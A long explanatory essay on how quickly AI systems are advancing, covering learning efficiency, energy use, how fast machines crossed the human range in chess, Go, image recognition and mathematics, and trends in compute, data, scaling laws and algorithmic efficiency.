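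Copying also transfers what a model has learned much faster than people can teach each other by speaking. One study found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in all 17 languages it measured, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*. A large model might fill a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A fast data-centre link can move that in about a quarter of an hour, whereas reciting it at the rate of speech would take 6,500 years. Much of the file is surely redundant, so the comparison overstates the machine's advantage, but people can't copy any of their training to each other as a file.

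Some forecasts combine the two advantages. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, for instance, describes a future laboratory with over 100,000 times as many automated researchers as its few hundred human ones, eventually running at ten times human speed or more. But counting copies of a model as if they were people is misleading, because the copies all have the same gaps in their knowledge, while people have had different educations. Copies can produce different answers and check each other's work, but they may all miss an error that comes from their shared training.

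### Learning in less time, from more data

Learning can be fast in the sense of taking little time or taking little experience. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Sotala, 2016) draws this distinction using the board game Go. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo for perhaps a year when it beat Lee Sedol, who had been a professional since 1995. That is roughly a twentyfold advantage in time. But AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need almost 1,700 years to play that many.

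Machines can practise on this scale because a computer can play many games in parallel. Sotala observed that this works best where software can simulate the whole activity, as it can for a board game. A program that practises social skills against its own model of people needs outside data to learn where that model is wrong.

Language shows the same pattern. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, and a large language model takes in roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as many. Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person reading 238 words a minute without stopping would need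 90,000 years to read that much.

The comparison may be unfair to the machine, because a child also learns by looking, touching and listening. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. On this view, the child's apparent efficiency comes from a richer source of data.

Zheng and Meister give a reason to doubt that raw bytes are the right measure. In one experiment, researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed. But the kittens could have learned only one thing from the stripes, that edges in their world lay within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and that is roughly two bits of information. Blind children are a simpler counterexample, since they learn to talk without any of the visual data LeCun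 counts.

Evolution better explains why language models need more data than people do. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, whereas a model starts from random numbers. This explains the human advantage but doesn't remove it, because people still use that structure. Part of the gap also exists because models learn a wider range of things, since their trillions of words of training text cover law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child learns.

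### Training on a child's share of words

A cleaner test gives the machine about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, says children need fewer than 100 million words to learn a language. It also notes that ordinary language models used 1,000 to 10,000 times more and still did worse than people on many tests.

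*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent full results. The organisers let models go over the text repeatedly, up to a total of a billion words in the main category. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which orders the training text deliberately, such as from easy to hard, but the most effective entries instead changed the model's design or its training task. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category trained its model to guess hidden words, changing the pattern of hidden words as training went on. Some entries in that category beat the organisers' baselines, which included the previous year's winning method, but *Findings* reports no such success in the 100-million-word category.

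The organisers had also hoped to test the models by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, as people do with ordinary chatbots. They gave up because models trained on so little text could not reliably learn that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite research suggesting that models develop the internal mechanisms for it only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times what a child needs to learn to speak. Large models can learn a task from a few examples, but so far they have needed a great deal of training text to gain that ability.

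*BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new multilingual category, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes tests that compare a model's learning with human reading times and the ages at which children learn words. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) drew 18 teams. The entry with the best score for language understanding, 60.99, came sixth overall, so no single recipe was best at everything. None of these competitions has yet produced a model that learns language as well as a child does from the same number of words. This doesn't show that it can't be done, since the teams are small and their budgets are tiny compared with those of the leading companies.

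### Learning after release

A new employee can learn from a mistake and still avoid it years later. The leading language models in 2026 still usually have fixed parameters, so they can adapt only within a session. A model given the manual for an unfamiliar machine can answer questions about the machine immediately, often faster than a person could find the right page, but it retains nothing it learned after the session ends.

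Developers work around this in many products by saving notes about a user or a project and loading the relevant ones into later sessions. Notes work well for facts and preferences but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, just as a person can't learn to play the violin only by reading about it.

Companies could keep adjusting a model's parameters while it is in use, but training on new material can damage abilities the model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that changed every day would also be hard to test for safety. So most lasting learning doesn't happen until the next round of training. Every copy then gets the improvement at once, whereas a hospital that discovers a better technique has to teach it to each surgeon separately.

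### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a high-end AI chip draws 700 or more. If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, is right, the brain gets about 35 times as much useful calculation from each watt. At the bottom of his range, 10¹³, the chip would get more from each watt than the brain does.

A machine can still use less energy than a brain to finish a piece of work, because one server handles many users at once. If a server draws 10 kilowatts and writes 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, each token takes one joule. The 2,000-word document would then take 2,700 joules, or about 103,000 with 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The writer's brain uses 576,000 joules over an eight-hour day. With a million tokens of reasoning, the model would use more than the brain.

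Machines use the most energy during training. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 31 million chip-hours at up to 700 watts per chip, or about 22 million kilowatt-hours, which would power more than 6,000 brains for those 20 years. If a company runs more copies of the model than that, the training energy per copy is less than one brain uses over the same period.

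## How quickly have machines passed through the range of human skill?

The rate claim is easiest to test on single skills that both people and machines have. For some of these, researchers can date when a machine reached the level of a human beginner and when it passed the best people. The research group AI Impacts (2020) has compiled such histories for chess, Go, image recognition and other skills.

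The years in between depend on how fast machines improve and on how far apart beginners and champions are:

crossing time = width of the human range / machine improvement per year

A short crossing can therefore mean that machines improved quickly, or only that people are all fairly similar at the task.

### Chess, Go and image recognition

Chess players have Elo ratings calculated from their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points in their games. Beginners rate around 800, and the highest human rating in the records used here is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at 800 in 1957 and lists Rybka, rated 2902 in 2006, as the first program to outrate every person. Programs therefore took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining about 43 points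 a year. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a graph that gives no source.

Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they surpassed human players. The top program rating rose about 47 points a year from 2006, reaching 3558 by July 2020. Carlsen's peak rating is only 31 points above Kasparov's, and AI Impacts thinks some of that gain came from studying the machines. Ratings from games between programs are only roughly comparable with human ones, but the difference in pace is far too large for that to matter.

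Machines took more than 30 years to pass through the range of human skill at Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest and reached the top in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading player, Ke Jie. Chess programmers could write down useful rules, such as the value of each piece, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody found rules that worked well for Go. The best programs still played at the level of strong amateurs in the early 2010s. AlphaGo then learned from records of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero from games against itself, so programs passed through most of the professional range in two or three years.

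Machines crossed the human range faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows, from a thousand categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that the best program was wrong 28.2% of the time in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Untrained people were wrong about 19% of the time and a practised annotator 5.1%, so programs took three years to cross the range. The human figures come from few people. The first is the median of five, including the researchers themselves, and the second comes from the better of two annotators. Earlier programs had also needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained level.

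The contest's error rate halved about every two years. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker (2018), the machine's error rate on such tasks typically falls exponentially, passes the human rate, which stays flat, and keeps falling. Progress on ImageNet continued after 2015 but more slowly.

### How AlphaZero taught itself

The fastest crossing on record took hours. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with the rules of a game and no examples of good play. It learned in a loop:

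1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. At first its numbers are random, so both are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program explores 800 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good forecasts and that it has rarely tried. How often it visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
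3. The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce the quantity (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the numbers small.
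5. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network.

The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to predict, without searching, the moves that the search took 800 continuations to find, so the next search starts from a better first guess.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It took less than two hours to pass the champion program in shogi, or Japanese chess, and eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol at Go. The full chess training run lasted nine hours and covered 44 million games. It used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to train the network. In a 100-game match after training, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions,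 which probably weakened it.

The improvement then levelled off. The first four hours of training had taken the program from random moves to the level of the best chess software. The last five added about 100 Elo points, the lead implied by scoring 64 points out of 100. The slowdown may come partly from the rating scale, since Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws between strong players compress Elo ratings, and partly from the engineers making the training adjustments smaller as the run went on. The program had not reached the limit of chess skill, since other programs later earned higher ratings.

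AlphaZero differs from the intelligence explosion Good described, though it is sometimes called a small one, because its training loop improved only the network's weights. People had chosen the learning procedure, the network's design and the chips, which all stayed the same throughout, whereas Good's machine would have redesigned them. The four-hour figure also doesn't replace the 49 years. It covers only the program's training, and much of the 49 years went into finding methods and building chips that made such programs possible.

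The game also supplied nearly ideal conditions for learning. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, because the rules determine exactly what each move does. It could see the whole board, and it always had an opponent of its own strength. Every game ended in a clear result, and the chips played nearly 1,400 games a second. A doctor choosing a treatment has none of these advantages, because nobody fully knows the rules that govern the patient's body, the outcome may take years to appear, and the doctor can't replay the case with a different drug.

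### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has one of these advantages, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. The best known of these languages is Lean, in which a proof is code and a small program called the kernel verifies every step.

Machines arguably reached beginner level in competition mathematics in 2022, when Google's Minerva model answered about half the questions on a benchmark of school competition problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics had scored about 40% on the same benchmark. The International Mathematical Olympiad, for the world's best school pupils, is far harder. In 2024, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's Olympiad, one short of a gold medal, though they needed up to three days for some problems. One of them, AlphaProof, used AlphaZero's learning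 method with the proof checker Lean in place of the rules of chess.

DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 in 2025, and a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored the full 42 points in July 2026, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so that year, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Machines thus went from beginner level to matching the best contestants in about four years, and they can't score any higher on this test.

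Research mathematics has no rating, so the clearest markers are the open problems that AI has helped to solve. In 2026 these came quickly:

- **April:** OpenAI used a model to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. The Lean project lists it among the year's milestones.
- **May:** An OpenAI model resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as the first somewhat famous problem to fall to a language model.
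- **September:** OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote the full result in Lean. Its AI also overtook a new human record on the gaps between prime numbers, as Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, recounts.
- **October:** OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.
- **November:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Open since 1859, it limits how far the number of primes can stray from a known formula.

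Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. One independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement. But Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

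Machines took six months to go from a somewhat famous problem to the most famous one. That is very fast, but it doesn't quite measure machines overtaking people. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Human mathematicians were also close behind, or possibly level. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

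### Where the search for curves got stuck

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, thinks AI is most useful for exploring a thousand dead ends to find a connection people had missed. The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows how far this approach can go and where it may stop.

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one over the next 18 years. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the record in days. Others have since reached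 32.

Such a record is easy to check but harder to find. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) prints one of the new curves with 32 points on it, and a computer can quickly confirm that they are independent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 19 November that searchers had gone through about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, although one searcher, Samuel Li, found new surfaces on which to use it. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three, thinks answering this would take a "genuine new idea", and nobody, human or machine, seems to have one.

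This is good evidence that fast search doesn't automatically produce new concepts, but weaker evidence that AI can't produce them, because the Riemann proof appeared the next day and mathematicians don't yet know what ideas it contains.

### Driving and housework

Driving has gone much more slowly. In 2004, no vehicle finished a desert race for driverless cars organised by the American defence research agency DARPA, and the best covered about seven miles. Five finished a year later. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened fully driverless rides to the public in 2020, and by September 2026 it served 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company still expands area by area. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such expansion in October.

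Waymo's driverless service is now in regular use, with 1.53 million rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Permits and the cost of cars have also slowed its spread, so the area it covers understates the software's skill. But more than twenty years after the desert race, no company offers a car that can drive itself everywhere, whereas a person who learns to drive in Phoenix can drive in Boston the next day.

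Much of the difficulty with driverless cars is checking that they are safe. US road crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Companies also use simulators, but simulated pedestrians are only as realistic as the company's model of how pedestrians behave.

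Household robots face a similar problem with less data. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates machines as superhuman at poker but below people in dexterity, except on specific tasks. The internet holds trillions of words that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly any data on how hard a hand grips a wet glass. A robot has to collect much of that data itself, in real kitchens and in real time, and some of its mistakes cause damage.

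### What separates fast crossings from slow ones

| Skill | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Time between | Main source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years | Rules of the game |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years | Rules of the game |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | Pictures labelled by people |
| Competition mathematics | 2022 | 2026 | About 4 years | Known answers and proof checking |
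| Driving | 2005, on a desert course | Not yet on all roads | Over 20 years so far | Real roads and imperfect simulators |

In the fast cases, there was at least one way to check a machine's answers easily. Chess and Go could be simulated perfectly, image recognition had over a million labelled examples, and mathematics has proof checkers as well as a vast written record to learn from. Driving and housework have weaker forms of simulation, labelled data and automatic checking.

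Chess took 49 years even though feedback was easy to get, because feedback helps only once there are learning methods and chips that can use it. That is why the crossings that began after 2010 look so much shorter than the earlier ones. The contrast is also partly due to selection, because people build contests around tasks that are easy to score. Williams points out that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

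Many jobs contain both kinds of task. A programmer can test in seconds whether a change makes code run faster, but may need a year to learn whether customers wanted the product. If the pattern holds, machines will pass the best people at the first task long before they pass them at the second.

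## How fast are computing power and training data growing?

Image-recognition programs crossed the human range in three years partly because they ran on chips that the chess programmers of the 1960s didn't have. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, it doubles about every five months. For the most notable models of all kinds, it has grown slightly more slowly, at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

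### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Companies rarely publish the compute used to train a model, so Epoch usually estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 to try both methods. The model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 31 million chip-hours, at 40% of peak speed, give 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch estimates that the largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Few details of the leading companies' models have come out since early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

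Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips of each type the makers sell, largely from their revenue, and converts the totals into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. On this measure, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and the figures did not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

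The capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power rose 2.6-fold. He combined chip sales with an index that counts a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its computing power.

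Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why memory matters by modeling a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Fetching the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters for each new token takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one user or 800. The rack also has to fetch a stored record of each user's session, and longer sessions have larger records. Epoch calculated that the world's supply of Nvidia's newest chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. Agents often work with very long sessions, so they gain the most from faster memory.

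That earlier model estimated that capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, but it used a different method and covered only some chips. Li expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow, and a single year is too short to establish a trend.

Even the slowest of these rates is far above the 2% to 4% a year of collective human progress. But the rates measure what goes into AI, not how capable it becomes. They also don't support the acceleration claim, because training compute has grown at a roughly steady percentage rate and growth in chip sales has slowed.

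### Better chips and more chips

Computing power can grow because chips get faster or because companies buy more of them. Nvidia's H100 performs about 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations per second as its predecessor, the A100. According to Epoch AI's database, it costs about twice as much and is rated to use 1.75 times as much power. Buyers got roughly 50% more computing per dollar and 80% more per watt. The rest of the gain came from paying more and using more power.

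*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, which together gives the 2.5-fold yearly growth in performance. More recently, the number of chips has mattered more in some cases. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, doubled from its second quarter of 2026 to its third. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and each was about 21% more powerful on average.

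Engineers can keep improving chips on a constant budget, but buying more chips each year requires more spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year. If that continues, a company that wants five times as much compute next year has to spend 5 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.8 times as much. Improvement may have sped up recently. In 2025, big cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70%, and the computing power newly installed worldwide rose 2.7-fold, more than a 30% improvement would explain. The companies may also have spent a larger share of that money on chips.

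### Who pays

The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure is almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

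This can't go on for long. In Epoch's example, two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would hold 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean roughly tripling worldwide spending on AI data centres and chips every year. That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output, so two years of tripling would bring it to about 9%. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

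Spending is still rising, though more slowly than that. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total about $740 billion, not all of it for AI. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 spending at roughly $410 billion, so the total is up about 80%.

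These companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but they are becoming less able to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the capital spending of the four and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Linford (2026) reports in *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers* that Amazon spent more than $77 billion in one quarter, over twice its cash flow. Companies that spend more than their cash flow have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings.

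That makes them more dependent on investors, who grew nervous in the autumn. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters linked the sell-off to doubts about financing and returns, and to fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

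The fall in share prices doesn't cancel data centres that are already half finished. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count just under $1 trillion of binding data centre leases signed between January and mid-October. The fall is therefore more likely to affect construction from 2028 onwards than in 2027, unless some tenants can't pay.

### Power, memory and packaging

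Running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, around the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI gets this figure by adding up the chips' rated power and multiplying by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other equipment. OpenAI's data centres went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Forecasts of how much data-centre capacity companies can build vary widely. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect about 50 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027, about as much as the world had built in total up to 2024. They mention an investor, Brad Gerstner, who expects about 25. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage of construction on just 40 sites, which gives its higher forecast some support. But it also reports absent workers and late equipment, and it has an interest in a booming market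 because it sells data on the industry.

If the buildings are finished on time, chips may become the main shortage. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of very fast memory and a delicate packaging step that joins them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and packaging as the limits on output in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors could become the tightest constraint in 2027 and 2028. New chip factories take years to build, so more spending can't remove this limit quickly.

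### What ten times the compute buys

Companies keep paying because more compute has reliably produced better models. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error (or "loss") measures how surprised it is, on average, by the real one. Researchers have found that this error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

L = E + k × C^(−α)

Here L is the error and C is the training compute. E is the part of the error no model could remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The rest, k × C^(−α), is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as compute grows. This relationship is called a scaling law.

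If α is 0.063, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.063), or 0.865, a cut of about 14%. Another tenfold increase cuts what remains by 14% again. Halving the reducible error requires about 60,000 times the compute, which would take nearly seven years to reach at fivefold growth a year.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported an exponent of about 0.05, using a simpler formula without E. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted a different formula, which implies an exponent of about 0.15 when a company balances model size and training data well.

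| Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1 million times |
| 0.063 | 14% | 60,000 times |
| 0.15 | 29% | About 100 times |

All three are poor returns by ordinary standards, so spending has to grow by multiples. But a small cut in average error can bring a large gain in ability. Even a weak model can predict most tokens well, such as those in the second half of a common phrase. Improvement comes mostly on hard tokens, such as those in the last line of a calculation, which are too rare to change the average much.

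Errors also compound over long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. If that chance falls by 14%, to 0.86%, the agent succeeds 1.3% of the time, about twice as often. This is only an illustration, because the chance of a mistake in a task is not the same as the error in a scaling law. Scaling laws predict the average error well, but not which abilities a model will gain or when.

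### How much text is left?

Larger models need more text as well as more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion. If compute grows fivefold in a year, training data should therefore grow about 2.2 times. Training sets have grown a little faster than that, doubling about every eight months, according to the Stanford AI Index as summarised in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

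People write new text much more slowly than that. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated the remaining supply. They started with the text on the public web, lowered the total to account for low-quality and duplicate pages, and raised it because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. They arrived at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, they expected companies to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

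An earlier version of the paper, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026. The researchers pushed the date back after others showed that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and articles, and that repeating text up to about four times does little harm. The revised forecast still looks reasonable. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. If training sets doubled every eight months from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the spring of 2027. But the companies with the strongest models keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to that figure. These companies may also have deliberately slowed the growth of their training sets and put the compute into other kinds of training.

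### Practice instead of reading

One substitute is synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from, but careless use of it damages the models trained on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this doesn't happen if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do.

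Still, a model that only rewrites what it knows adds no new information. A checker can add some, because it separates right answers from wrong ones. In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program tests them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way without human-written solutions, and the model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

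DeepSeek still relied on human text, since it started with a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Practice also yields little information for the compute it uses. A model training on ordinary text gets a correction at every token, but in practice it may get only a single "right" or "wrong" for a solution of 10,000 tokens.

Automatic checking can therefore replace a lot of human text in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to test. It helps much less with facts, because a model can't work out a drug's side effects by practising, and with writing such as eulogies, which no program can reliably grade. For these, companies still need human writing or new sources such as private records, video and experiments.

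### If spending stopped growing

If spending stopped growing, computing power would still grow, but more slowly. Suppose the world's AI computing power has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, companies then spend the same amount every year, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power than the year before. If no chips wear out, the total grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Annual growth then gradually falls towards 1.3-fold, the rate at which computing power per dollar improves.

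Epoch does not expect growth to stop suddenly. New chip purchases would remain large relative to the existing stock for several years, and better training methods would let each chip achieve more. A leading company could also sustain its own growth for a while by taking chips from others.

If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in 17 months. At 1.3-fold a year, that takes almost nine years. With an exponent of 0.063, extra compute would cut reducible error by about 10% a year at the faster rate and by less than 2% at the slower one.

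## How fast are AI algorithms becoming more efficient?

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much performance a company gets from a given amount of training compute. It doubles when better methods or data let the company reach the same performance with half the compute. Estimates of its growth range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold. The disagreement over efficiency therefore greatly affects estimates of how fast machine learning is advancing.

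### How researchers measure efficiency

A new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f if it matches an old method's performance with 1/f as much compute. To estimate the yearly gain, researchers collect models with known release dates, benchmark scores and training compute. They fit a relationship between the three, then calculate how much less compute would reach the same score a year later.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to measure how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient. One is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that successively reached it with the least compute, and draw a trend line through them. With few models, the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain every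 month, or about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which gives steadier results but relies on more assumptions. In a 2024 model, Ho assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. This is clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it could lower the estimate by almost a factor of ten.

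### From 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

The most cited estimate, from Ho (2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pre-training fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

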